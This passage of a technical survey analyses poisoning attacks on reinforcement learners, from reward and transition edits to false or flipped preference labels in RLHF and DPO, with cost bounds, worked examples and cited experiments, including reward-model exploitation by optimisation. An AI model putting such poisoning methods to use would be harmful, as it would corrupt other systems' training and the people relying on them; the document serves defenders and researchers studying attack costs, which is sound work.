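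In the chain, both actions in a state give the same reward, so a transition attack can favour the target only by changing where the actions lead. This limits the margin the attack can impose, but the exact threshold is less certain because a heuristic search can miss an attack that exists. The costs the search finds are therefore only upper bounds on the minimum attack cost, and a defender can't assume that attacks below them are impossible.

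The convex programs were also much faster to solve. The table gives average run times in seconds for chains of different lengths.

| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Joint, non-target actions only | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 14.98 | 126.97 |
| Joint | 8.35 | 42.45 | 273.20 |

The problems in the first two rows are convex programs. The attack costs in the last two rows depend on how many candidates the heuristic tries, so an attacker can lower them by searching longer.

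### Is there a fast exact method?

A related result suggests that there may not be one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied a model whose transition probabilities may be wrong by up to a given L1 distance in each row. They proved that it is NP-hard to find the transitions within these limits that most reduce one policy's lead over another. A defender faces the same kind of problem when checking whether a given β is enough to stop a policy from being optimal.

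The difficulty is that the two policies share transitions. A change that lowers one policy's return may also lower the other's, so the attacker can't treat them separately. If one policy's transitions are known exactly, its return is constant, and Petrik and colleagues show that the problem can then be solved in polynomial time. The same simplification makes non-target-only attacks convex.

Their theorem covers any pair of policies, but a defender only has to compare a policy with its neighbours, which may be easier. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) noted in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had formally analysed the complexity of attacks on transitions alone.

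### Attacks through a second agent

Mohammadi and colleagues studied an attacker who controls a second agent in the victim's environment but can't edit the rewards or transitions directly. The victim's rewards and transitions depend on both agents' actions, so the attacker can alter them by changing the second agent's policy. The attack cost measures how far that policy departs from its default.

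In their simplest example, the other agent plays a or b, and the victim can play a, play b or do nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the other agent, 0 for a mismatch and r, between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. By default, the other agent always plays a, so the victim does too. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the other agent plays a with probability p, the victim can try to match it and earn, on average, the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least 0.5. The attack can therefore achieve a margin of ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε.

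With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, for example, the other agent must play each action at most 55% of the time. The smallest change from the default is to play a 55% of the time and b 45%, an L1 change of 0.9. If r were 0.5, no behaviour by the other agent would work, but an attacker with access to the rewards could raise r to 1 + ε.

Even deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard in general. Mohammadi and colleagues proved this by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, as an attack problem. If the attacker can set rewards freely, a successful attack always exists. The problem is also easy when the other agent affects the victim's rewards but not its transitions, because the occupancies are then fixed.

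They used this special case to design a search for the general problem. The algorithm holds the occupancies fixed, solves a convex program for a small change to the other agent's policy, then recalculates the occupancies and repeats. They tested it on a two-agent version of the navigation task and on an inventory task in which the attacker controls demand. The algorithm found lower-cost attacks than versions that ignored the cost or took large steps. Attacks became harder as the required margin increased or the attacker's influence over the other agent decreased, and in some settings the search found no solution.

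### Newer attacks on dynamics

Later work relaxes the assumption that the attacker knows the model and can edit each transition probability. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu and colleagues train an attack against a substitute learner, then use it on a victim whose learning algorithm they don't know. During training, the attacker periodically adjusts settings that control the environment's dynamics.

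*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) describes an attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities but can replace the next state that the learner observes. The attacker sometimes substitutes a state drawn uniformly at random from a given set, so the learner sees a mixture of the original transitions and a uniform distribution. The attacker only has to choose the mixing weight for each state-action pair. In the modified two-state example, the smallest attack in the maximum norm has this form. It mixes the transitions of three actions with a uniform distribution over A and B, with a weight of 4/9 for each action.

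*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) extends transition attacks to world models, which are neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the next state. A planner chooses actions using these predictions, so an attacker can change the policy by altering the recorded next states. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes attacks on groups of learners and on federated systems, in which many agents train a shared model. In one such attack, a small number of malicious agents poisoned the whole system using only local observations.

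A victim that knows how an attacker alters the transitions may be able to reverse the changes. To prevent this, *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) makes the attack random. In its example, one side sends drones to test whether the other has a strong air defence. The defender tosses a coin to decide whether to show a strong defence, whatever its real defence is. The test then reveals nothing about the real defence, even if the side sending the drones knows about the coin toss.

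Lu and colleagues assume that each possible set of true dynamics has its own optimal policy, and that any other policy loses more than ε in value from at least one starting state. The victim's expected loss is then at least ε times the probability that its best guess about the true dynamics is wrong. If there are two equally likely possibilities and the victim has no useful information, this loss is at least ε/2. A wide margin therefore increases the loss when the attacker can hide the true dynamics completely, even though it makes it harder for a small change to make another policy optimal.

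## Measuring an attack by the return it destroys

An attack can make another policy optimal and still do little harm. The smallest reward change that stops "always stay" from being optimal leads the learner to adopt a policy that scores 0.95 under the true rewards, instead of 1. In their 2021 paper on defences, Banihashem and colleagues measure an attack by its influence, the best possible score minus the adopted policy's score, both under the true rewards. A defender can then ask how large a change must be to cause a given loss L.

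### A loss of L takes a reward change of at least L/2

Suppose no reward changes by more than η. A score is a weighted average of rewards, so no policy's score changes by more than η either. Let π* be the truly optimal policy and π̂ the one the planner adopts, and write ρ for true scores and ρ̂ for scores under the altered rewards. Then:

ρ(π*) − ρ(π̂) = [ρ(π*) − ρ̂(π*)] + [ρ̂(π*) − ρ̂(π̂)] + [ρ̂(π̂) − ρ(π̂)] ≤ η + 0 + η = 2η.

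The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is optimal under the altered rewards, so a loss of L requires η to be at least L/2. If the attacker also wants the new policy to win by a score margin of ε, the middle bracket is at most −ε and η must be at least (L + ε)/2. A planner that returns a policy within e of the best can lose up to 2η + e.

This bound needs no knowledge of the transitions, and it doesn't weaken as the discount factor approaches 1. A defender who does know the occupancies can sharpen it. Adding the first and last brackets gives

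L ≤ (d^π* − d^π̂) · (R − R̂) ≤ ‖d^π* − d^π̂‖_dual × cost.

The difference between two occupancy measures is at most 2 in the L1 norm, √2 in the L2 norm and 1 in the maximum norm. So an attack that causes a loss of L must change the rewards by at least L/2 in the maximum norm, L/√2 in the L2 norm and L in the L1 norm.

In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem and colleagues proved a weaker lower bound of (1 − γ)L/2 on the L2 norm of the reward change. With γ = 0.9, the bound from occupancies is 14 times as large. They also proved a useful upper bound. Installing a policy that loses L requires a reward change of at most L/μ plus a term for the margin, where μ is the smallest share of time the policy spends in any state it visits. For "always move", L/μ is 1/0.5 = 2, and the exact minimum L2 change is 1. A policy that loses little can therefore be installed with a small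 reward change, unless it rarely visits some of its states.

The bound of 2η can be far too loose when the change includes reward shaping, which raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The shaped rewards used earlier differ from the originals by up to 10, so the bound allows a loss of 20, but the true loss is zero. Skalse and colleagues remove the shaping before measuring the change. They pick any fixed policy and add γV(s′) − V(s) to each reward, where V is that policy's value under the same rewards. With "always stay" as the fixed policy, the original and the shaped rewards both become 0 for staying and −1 for moving.

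Skalse and colleagues then rescale the results to a common size and measure the distance between them. They prove that this distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) had derived an upper bound from an earlier distance, EPIC. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither bound when the comparison covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones.

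### The loss curve of the two-state example

For each value of L, the loss curve shows the smallest change that can cause a loss of at least L. In the two-state example, the curve has only two steps because the three alternatives to "always stay" lose 0.05, 0.05 and 1. The table gives attack costs in the maximum norm as the required margin approaches zero.

| Loss of at least | Cheapest policy that causes it | Exact cost | Lower bound L/2 |
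|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Either neighbour | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | Either neighbour | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | "Always move" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | "Always move" | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | "Always move" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A change of 0.05 is enough to make another policy optimal but destroys only 5% of the original policy's score. Destroying the whole score takes a change of 0.5, which exactly equals the bound because "always stay" and "always move" share no state-action pairs.

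Unlike the radius, the loss depends on where runs begin. If 99% of runs start in A, the neighbour that moves from B loses only 0.001, while the one that moves from A loses 0.099, just under the limit of 2 × 0.05. A change of 0.05 can still install either neighbour, so a defender who reports only the radius would treat the two attacks as equally serious.

### Transition changes

For transitions, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It limits how much a policy's value can differ between two models. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that each row of transition probabilities changes by at most β in the L1 norm. No state is then worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which can replace the value span in the earlier argument about joint changes. In terms of scores, the result is

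|ρ(π) − ρ̂(π)| ≤ η + γβ/(2(1 − γ)).

The argument with three brackets doubles this, so the planner's loss satisfies

L ≤ 2η + γβ/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is 2η + 9β when γ = 0.9 and 2η + 99β when γ = 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that errors in rewards are less severe than errors in transitions.

The lemma overstates the damage when β is large. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misdirect fresh probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − β/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − β/2)^t remains. If the altered rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the change in a policy's score is at most

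1 − (1 − η)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γβ/2).

An example shows that no smaller bound is possible. In the original model, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the altered model, each step carries some probability of moving from that state to one that gives no reward, which acts like a lower discount factor.

Doubling this bound gives a limit on the planner's loss, and an attacker can reach that limit too. Suppose a learner starts in state S, where it can work for a reward of 1 or rest for 0, and remains in S either way. Two other states can't be reached from S: H, which gives a reward of 1 every period forever, and Z, which gives 0. The attacker changes the dynamics so that the learner moves to Z after one in nine periods of work and to H after one in nine periods of rest, so β is 2/9. With γ = 0.9, working forever is worth V = 1 + 0.9 × (8/9)V, which gives V = 5. Resting is worth V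 = 0.9 × (8/9 × V + 1/9 × 10), which also gives 5. If the attacker makes both moves any more likely, the learner rests forever and loses its entire score, because resting earns 0 under the original dynamics.

With γ = 0.99, a leak of about 1% is enough. A reward attack would have to change both rewards by 0.5, whatever the discount factor.

The original two-state example is at the other extreme. Replacing 1/(1 − γ) with the actual value spans gives

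L ≤ 2η + γβ[span(V^π*) + span(V^π̂)]/2.

Both "always stay" and "always move" have a span of zero, so destroying the whole score still takes a reward change of 0.5, however much the attacker alters the transitions.

### Choosing between the margin and the loss curve

The margin and the radius are useful when any change of policy is a problem. For example, a safety reviewer may have approved one exact policy, or the rewards may leave out something important. If moving from B takes a robot past a person, and the rewards don't reflect this, a policy that scores only 0.05 lower may be much worse in practice.

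If the trusted rewards capture what matters, the loss curve is more informative. It is unaffected by ties between equally good policies, and it distinguishes attacks that destroy a little return from ones that destroy all of it.

### Why the full curve is hard to compute

An attacker who wants to reduce the return by at least L can target any policy that loses that much. For each such policy, the rewards that make it optimal by a given margin form a convex region, and the point in that region nearest the original rewards is easy to find. The union of these regions is generally not convex.

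The two neighbours of "always stay" show this. With rewards of 1.06 for staying in A, 0 for moving from A, 0.94 for staying in B and 0.06 for moving from B, the best policy is "stay in A, move in B". Swapping the two states' rewards makes "move in A, stay in B" the best policy. Each attack causes a loss of 0.05. Averaging the rewards from the two attacks gives 1 for staying and 0.03 for moving, which makes "always stay" optimal again.

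A defender could solve one program per policy and keep the lowest-cost solution, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Banihashem and colleagues identified the same difficulty for a designer who wants the learner to avoid forbidden actions, which led to the NP-hardness result described earlier. Their proof encodes the exact set cover problem. Given 3k elements and a list of triples, the problem is to decide whether k of the triples cover every element exactly once.

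Each element becomes a state in which a forbidden action is too attractive, and each triple becomes a later state that the permitted actions can lead to. Raising the reward in a triple's state by 1 fixes all three of its elements. One further state has a forbidden action that leads to a random triple, so raising the rewards of too many triples makes that action attractive. Each element state is copied many times, so fixing the copies directly requires a large total change. If an exact cover exists, a change with an L2 cost of √k succeeds; otherwise, every successful change has a far higher L2 cost.

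The theorem applies to sets of policies defined by the actions permitted in each state. A loss threshold defines a different kind of set, so it doesn't follow that computing the loss curve is NP-hard. But the defender faces the same combinatorial explosion in possible targets.

Banihashem and colleagues also give a practical search that simplifies the problem by having the designer choose one permitted policy and make it win by ε. This raises the objective by at most (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|), where μ_min is the smallest positive share of time that any policy spends in a state. The guarantee can be weak. In the two-state example with ε = 0.1, the bound on the increase is 4, although the total cost of making even "always move" win by that margin is only about 1.1.

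Their algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, starts from the permitted policy with the highest true score and computes the cost of installing it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, beginning with those where the chosen action trails the original optimal action by the most. In each state it rules out the chosen action, finds the best remaining policy and computes the new cost. It keeps the first change that improves the objective and repeats the search until no change helps.

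The table compares the method with two simpler methods on three navigation tasks. One of the simpler methods installs the permitted policy with the highest score. The other, QGreedy, minimizes the largest shortfall in action value. Each entry is the L2 cost minus the true score, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | Highest-scoring permitted policy | QGreedy | Constrain&Optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
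| Avoid a cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoid a goal that attackers could exploit | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keep off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the second task, the forbidden goal has a reward of 50, and the two permitted goals have rewards of 10 and 5. The algorithm sends the learner to the goal with a reward of 5 because this requires a much smaller change to the rewards.

A defender can adapt this kind of search to look for policies that lose at least L and that an attacker can induce at low attack cost. The attack cost of each policy found is an upper bound on the minimum attack cost of causing that loss, and L/2 is a lower bound. If the lowest upper bound is close to L/2, the defender doesn't need to compute the exact curve.

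### Rewards that are accurate only on average

All of these bounds limit the error in every single reward. Someone who learns rewards from data usually knows only the average error over some distribution D of state-action pairs. Let e = Σ D(s,a)|R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| be that average. Multiplying and dividing by D in the earlier inequality gives

L ≤ e × max over (s,a) of |d^π*(s,a) − d^π̂(s,a)| / D(s,a).

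The second factor is large when the adopted policy often takes actions that are rare in the data. Suppose 99% of the data in the two-state example come from staying, split equally between A and B, and 1% from moving. If the learned rewards for moving are too high by slightly more than 1, the planner adopts "always move" and loses its whole score, yet the average error is only about 0.01. The formula gives the same loss, 0.01 × 0.5/0.005 = 1. If the data were spread equally over the four state-action pairs, an average error below 0.5 could not have caused this loss.

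*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, which is the loss relative to the best policy. But for any fixed level of expected error, some realistic data distributions still permit high regret. In the example, if the data on moving were ten times rarer, a tenth of the average error could cause the same loss. The paper also shows that similar problems remain when training penalizes the learner for departing from a reference policy, as is common for language models.

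*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses that penalized case, with a cheap automated judge standing in for expert ratings. The regret is at most half the optimization pressure times a coverage factor times the judge's error variance on the labelled data. The coverage factor plays the same role as the ratio above.

Their model of the problem has one good output and K bad ones. Suppose the original language model produces a bad output once in 1,000 attempts. Experts rate bad outputs −1 and the good one 0, but the judge rates bad outputs +1 and the good one 0. The judge's average error on the original model's outputs is only 0.002. Optimizing against the judge multiplies each output's probability by e^(b × reward) and rescales, where b is the optimization pressure. With b = 10, about 96% of outputs become bad.

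Collecting more expert labels on typical outputs helps little. If K = 100 and the correction fixes only labeled outputs, the paper's theorem implies that even 70,000 labels leave at least 72% of outputs bad, with 95% confidence. About 1,540 labels are enough to correct every bad output if the sample covers the models that optimization could produce. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, such samples reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, while samples from the original model did not.

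Heavier optimization makes the problem worse. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Its worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √N times the root-mean-square error of the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this happens because optimization can concentrate on the responses that the reward model overrates most.

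According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a planner that takes the estimated rewards at face value needs data on every policy it might adopt, while the guarantee for a pessimistic planner requires data only on the optimal policy. An attacker targeting a face-value planner would therefore tamper with the rewards for actions that the data rarely cover. In the two-state example, an auditor who checks only the average error could find a discrepancy of 0.01 and miss an attack that destroys the entire score.

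## From a model to a dataset: the cost in records and preference labels

Many learners build their model from a log of past decisions, so the attacker has to edit records. If an action appears only once in the log, a single edit sets its estimated reward. With 100 appearances, the estimate is an average, and shifting it by the same amount requires 100 times as much total change to the recorded rewards. The cost of installing a policy therefore depends on how often each action was recorded, as well as on the margins calculated so far.

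### How edited records reach the policy

The learner studied by Ma and colleagues plans on its estimated model as if it were the truth, an approach known as certainty equivalence. If the log holds n(s,a) records of a state-action pair, r_t is the reward in record t and r̂_t is its altered value, the attack is:

minimize (Σ_t |r̂_t − r_t|^p)^(1/p)
subject to R̂(s,a) = average of r̂_t over the n(s,a) records of the pair,
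Q(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + g for every a ≠ π†(s).

The action values Q depend on R̂ through the same linear equations as in the attack on a complete model. The averages are linear too, so the program is still convex. Every state-action pair needs at least one record, or its average is undefined.

Ma and colleagues proved that some optimal attack changes all the records of a pair by the same amount. The planner sees only the average, so an attacker who has changed the records of a pair unequally can replace each change with the mean change and still install the same policy. This never raises the cost, because evening out a list of numbers while keeping its sum cannot increase any of the norms used here. Shifting the average of a pair by δ(s,a) then costs n(s,a)·|δ(s,a)|^p before taking the root, and the whole attack costs

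(Σ_s,a n(s,a) |δ(s,a)|^p)^(1/p).

A defender can therefore reuse the program for a complete model and add the record counts as weights.

Equal shifts can be one of several optimal attacks, depending on the norm. To raise the average of 100 records by 0.02, an attacker can add 0.02 to each record or add 2 to a single record. Both changes have an L1 norm of 2, but the L2 norm is 0.2 for the equal shift and 2 for the single change.

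### Bounds from the clean data

Ma and colleagues also bounded the attack cost without solving the program. Let Q⁰ be the optimal action values in the model estimated from the clean data, and let

Δ = max over s of [ max over a ≠ π†(s) of Q⁰(s,a) − Q⁰(s,π†(s)) + g ]⁺.

Δ is the target's largest shortfall in any state, including the gap the attacker wants to impose. If the log has T records, and the least-recorded pair has n_min of them, then

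½(1−γ)Δ · n_min^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1+γ)Δ · T^(1/p).

(They write α for p.)

The upper bound comes from an explicit attack that raises the action values of the target's actions by Δ/2 and lowers all the others by Δ/2, which puts every target action ahead by at least g. Converting these action values back into rewards changes the reward in each of the T records by at most (1+γ)Δ/2. For the lower bound, closing the largest shortfall at any state requires some action value to move by at least Δ/2. This requires the average reward of some state-action pair to move by at least (1−γ)Δ/2, and that pair has at least n_min records.

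In the two-state example with one record per pair, the target policy "always move" and g = 1, Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. The bounds put the minimum L1 cost between 0.1 and 7.6, and its true value is 4. The attack in the proof achieves this minimum. It raises the value of "move" from 9 to 10 and lowers the value of "stay" from 10 to 9, so the best value in each state remains 10 and every reward changes by exactly 1. The upper bound is loose because it also allows for a change in the best value.

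### Rarely recorded actions are cheap to alter

Now suppose the log holds 100 records of staying and one of moving in each state. "Always move" requires the increases in the two average rewards for moving, plus the decreases in the two for staying, to total at least 4. Shifting an average by 1 costs 100 in the L1 norm for staying but only 1 for moving. The attacker therefore raises the two recorded rewards for moving by 2 each and leaves the other 200 records unchanged, for a total cost of 4. With 100 records of every state-action pair, shifting any average by 1 would cost 100, so the total would be 400.

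| Records per state (staying, moving) | L1 cost of "always move" | L2 cost | Maximum cost | Bounds on the L1 cost | L1 cost of dislodging "always stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.1 to 7.6 | 0.1 |
| 100, 1 | 4 | 2.81 | 1 | 0.1 to 384 | 1 |
| 100, 100 | 400 | 20.00 | 1 | 10 to 760 | 10 |

The first four cost columns use g = 1, and the last gives the limit at which another policy ties. Each coefficient in the neighbour's inequality is divided by the number of records for its pair, and the limit is the gap divided by the largest of these ratios in absolute value. For the neighbour that moves from B, the coefficients are 10, −9 and −1. With 100 records of staying and one of moving, the largest ratio is 1/1, so an attacker needs to raise a single recorded reward by 1.

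The maximum norm is the same in all three rows, so a defender who measures only the largest change to any record will not notice that the middle dataset is far more exposed. The theorem's bounds don't help much in detecting this either, because they depend only on the scarcest pair and the total number of records.

Limits on rewards make a large difference when the data are uneven. If all recorded rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can't set a reward of 2 for moving. To impose a gap of 1, the attacker must then give every record of moving a reward of 1 and every record of staying a reward of 0, which alters all 202 records. For a smaller gap g, the attacker can set both rewards for moving to 1 and lower the average reward for staying in each state to 1 − g, at a total cost of 2 + 200g. When g is 0.01, the attacker can do this by altering only four records: the two for moving,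 and one for staying in each state.

An attacker may be able to add records but not edit existing ones. If the dataset has 100 records of staying in B, each with a reward of 1, adding 12 more with a reward of 0 lowers the average to 100/112, or 0.893, which is below the 0.9 threshold where "always stay" stops being optimal. With 1,000 original records, the attacker needs to add 112. The number needed grows in proportion to the clean data as long as there is a limit on how extreme each false record can be.

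The results on transition dynamics extend to data by the same reasoning. Editing the next state in k of a state-action pair's n records changes its estimated transition probabilities by at most 2k/n in the L1 norm. In the modified example where staying in B earns 2, an attacker who could tamper only with the action of moving from A had to cut that action's success rate to 1/9. That takes 89 edits if the log has 100 records of the action, and one edit if it has only one.

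### Controllers and the limits on their targets

The experiments of 2019 included a second kind of learner, a linear-quadratic regulator. This is a controller for a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state s and the control a, plus noise. Its loss, which takes the place of a negative reward, has the form

½sᵀWs + qᵀs + aᵀUa + c.

The learner estimates the system and the loss from the records, then computes the best control rule, which always has the form a = Ks + k.

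Here an attacker can install only some of the policies that are linear in the state, whereas in a table of states and actions an attacker who sets the rewards freely can install any deterministic policy. Nonlinear policies are excluded because the learner never considers them. Many linear policies are excluded because the learner only fits losses in which W is positive semidefinite and U is positive definite, so that distance and effort are never rewarded without limit.

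The simplest case shows what this excludes. Let the state and control be single numbers with s′ = s + a. The optimal gain is

K = −γX/(U + γX),

where X ≥ 0 comes from the equation for the long-run loss and U is positive. K therefore lies between −1 and 0, and the controller moves the state part of the way towards its set point. No permitted loss makes K = 0.5 optimal, which would push the state away, or K = −1.5, which would overshoot. Ma and colleagues avoid infeasible targets by having the attacker choose a loss first and take whatever rule is optimal for it.

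One test of the attack used a simulated vehicle and a log of 400 time steps. The clean controller drives the vehicle to the origin, and the target controller stops it one unit from it. The table lists this result with the earlier ones for the two grid worlds, which had one record per state-action pair.

| Task | L2 cost | L2 norm of original rewards | L1 cost | L1 norm of original rewards | Rewards changed in the L1 attack |
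|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid world | 2.64 | 21.61 | 3.27 | 105 | 1 |
| Second grid world | 0.38 | 11.09 | 1.05 | 121 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 5.44 | 2,088.57 | 10 of 400 |

The vehicle's L2 cost is 0.6% of the original norm, but the target was easy because its gain K is almost identical to the clean controller's and only the constant k differs. The cost is an upper bound, since Ma and colleagues solved a stricter convex version of the problem. The experiment does not show the cost of targeting a very different controller.

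### Counting false comparisons

Developers of language models often have no numerical rewards to record, so they ask people which of two responses is better and learn from the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner first fits a reward model to these comparisons, then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons. Both usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first option is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the first option's total reward minus the second's.

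*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) measures attack cost as the number of false comparisons an attacker must add to a clean dataset. Rewards are linear in features, R(s,a) = ω·φ(s,a), and the fitting procedure adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖² to keep ω small.

The score margin applies when the planner simply maximizes the learned reward. The attacker must then make the target policy ε-robust optimal. This requires the same |S|(|A| − 1) linear inequalities as before, but with differences in average features instead of differences in occupancy. The attacker can use any reward parameters ω† that satisfy them.

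How many comparisons does it take to produce a given ω†? Start with no clean data. A comparison whose options differ by z in their features pulls the parameters towards z with strength 1/(1 + e^u), where u = ω†·z is the learned difference in reward. The pull weakens as the learner comes to agree. For N identical comparisons, the pull balances the penalty when λω† = N·z/(1 + e^u). Taking the dot product with ω† gives

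λ‖ω†‖² = N · u/(1 + e^u).

The last fraction is never more than about 0.278, so N must be at least 3.6·λ‖ω†‖², and rounding this up is enough.

Building a preference dataset from scratch takes more comparisons for a wide margin but very few for a narrow one. In the two-state example, a single comparison can make the learner adopt "always move" if it labels a run that starts in A and always moves as preferred to a run that stays in A forever. The learner then infers a negative reward for staying in A, positive rewards for both moves, and zero for staying in B, which neither run includes.

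The attacker needs more false comparisons when the dataset also contains clean ones. Suppose there are 1,000 clean comparisons, half in each state, each preferring a single stay to a single move. The attacker adds comparisons of full runs that prefer always moving to always staying, half from each starting state. At the tipping point, where the learned rewards are all zero, each comparison's influence on the fit is proportional to its feature difference. A clean comparison contributes one stay and one move, a difference of 2. A false one contributes 10 discounted stays and 10 discounted moves, a difference of 20. The attacker therefore needs more than 1,000 × 2/20 = 100 false comparisons, so 102 are enough. If the false comparisons were also of single actions, the attacker would need just over 1,000.

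Nika and colleagues prove that, for a planner that maximizes the learned reward, some successful attack needs no more than

(2n̄ + λ)/0.278 · [ ε²|S||A|/σ² + ‖ω̄‖·ε√(|S||A|)/σ ]

comparisons, rounded up. Here n̄ is the number of clean comparisons, ω̄ the reward parameters they produce, and σ the smallest singular value of the matrix of feature differences between the target and its neighbours. A small σ means that the features barely distinguish the target from some combination of its neighbours, so the attacker needs large parameters to separate them. The theorem also requires the discount factor to be close enough to 1 for two runs to differ as much as the attack demands.

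*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes this work as showing that the attacker needs a number of false pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. The theorems prove less than that. The bounds that grow with n̄ are upper bounds, so they guarantee that an attack of that size exists but don't rule out a smaller one.

### When the learner stays near a reference policy

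When training penalizes departures from a reference policy μ, with strength set by a temperature τ, the best policy is randomized, and changing the rewards shifts its probabilities gradually. There is no margin to overcome, but the required change in reward depends on how far the target policy is from the reference. If the reference policy gives a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts and the attacker wants it half the time, the learned reward for that response must exceed the reward for the alternatives by τ·ln 999, or about 6.9τ.

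When some ω† reproduces the target policy exactly, Nika and colleagues bound the number of added comparisons by

[λ‖ω†‖² + 2n̄‖ω†‖/(1−γ)²] / 0.278.

A distant target needs a large ω†, and a large clean dataset again raises the bound.

For DPO they also have a lower bound. They treat each prompt as a separate decision, with no transitions, and describe policies by parameters θ. Up to rounding and a tolerance for near misses, the attacker needs at least

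3.6·λ‖θ† − θ_μ‖² − n̄

comparisons, where θ† and θ_μ belong to the target and the reference. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, this is about 360 minus the number of clean comparisons, so for a clean dataset of 360 or more it guarantees nothing. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference. The comparison rests on this lower bound, so it applies only when the target is very distant or the clean dataset small.

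The upper bounds assume that the attacker can find two options with any chosen difference in features. For a language model, the attacker would have to take a prompt and a response and write a second response whose internal representation differs from the first's by a given vector. Representations have many dimensions, and real sentences produce only some of the possible differences. The assumption fails even in the two-state example, where the discounted action counts of a run always add up to 10, so no two runs can differ by 10 in all four counts at once. An attacker limited to real options may need more comparisons than the upper bounds suggest, or may fail. The lower bound for DPO still holds, because limiting the attacker's options can't make the attack easier.

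### Flipping existing labels

A dishonest annotator can't write new responses but can report the wrong preference. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labels such an annotator must change to produce a chosen reward model. They assume that the features are fixed and that the attacker can set the probability of each label to any value between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest change to the labels is then a convex program, or a linear program if the change is measured in the L1 norm.

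A tabular learner uses only the average reward of each state-action pair, and a linear reward model uses only the label probabilities weighted by feature differences and summed over the data. All sets of labels with the same weighted sums produce the same reward model, so the attacker can pick the set closest to the honest labels. With 10,000 comparisons and 100 features, the attacker can adjust 10,000 probabilities and has to match only 100 sums. Kusaka and colleagues found that recalculating existing attacks in this way could substantially reduce the number of label flips, particularly when there were few features relative to the data. Adding comparisons doesn't necessarily protect a reward model, because it can give the attacker more ways to produce the same sums.

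An attacker can't flip a fraction of a real preference label. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that each flip in DPO with log-linear policies shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, whatever the current policy. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose vectors cancel the clean gradient at the target policy. Such a set may not exist, because the attacker can combine only the vectors already in the data, and deciding whether it exists is NP-hard. With several annotators per comparison, the attacker could flip only some of the labels for each one, which would bring the problem closer to the one Kusaka and colleagues solve.

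If features have length at most 1, flipping one preference label shifts the gradient by at most 2τ. If the clean gradient at the target has length G, the attacker therefore needs at least G/(2τ) flips, or slightly fewer if a near miss is acceptable. When the comparisons concern unrelated features, the shifts are at right angles to each other, so K flips move the gradient by at most 2τ√K and the attacker needs at least (G/2τ)² flips. For example, if the first bound is 10 flips, the second is 100.

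The paper tests its search methods on human preference data by planting an attack of known size and trying to recover it. When seven of 50 preference labels were flipped, both methods found all seven. The retrained policy was within 0.012 of the target in the L1 norm, and 0.224 from the clean policy. Every target was feasible by construction, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many flips an arbitrary target would need.

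### Offline deep reinforcement learning

For learners that use neural networks, researchers mostly measure how much an attack reduces return and don't compute the smallest attack. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) altered 1% of the records in datasets for three simulated robots and a driving task, changing the recorded states and actions by at most 5%. Returns fell by an average of 83% across four learning algorithms, and by 90% when the attacker could also use features from a trained network. An attacker who could see and edit only 1% of the data still cut one learner's return by 70%. A standard anomaly detector could barely tell the altered records from the clean ones.

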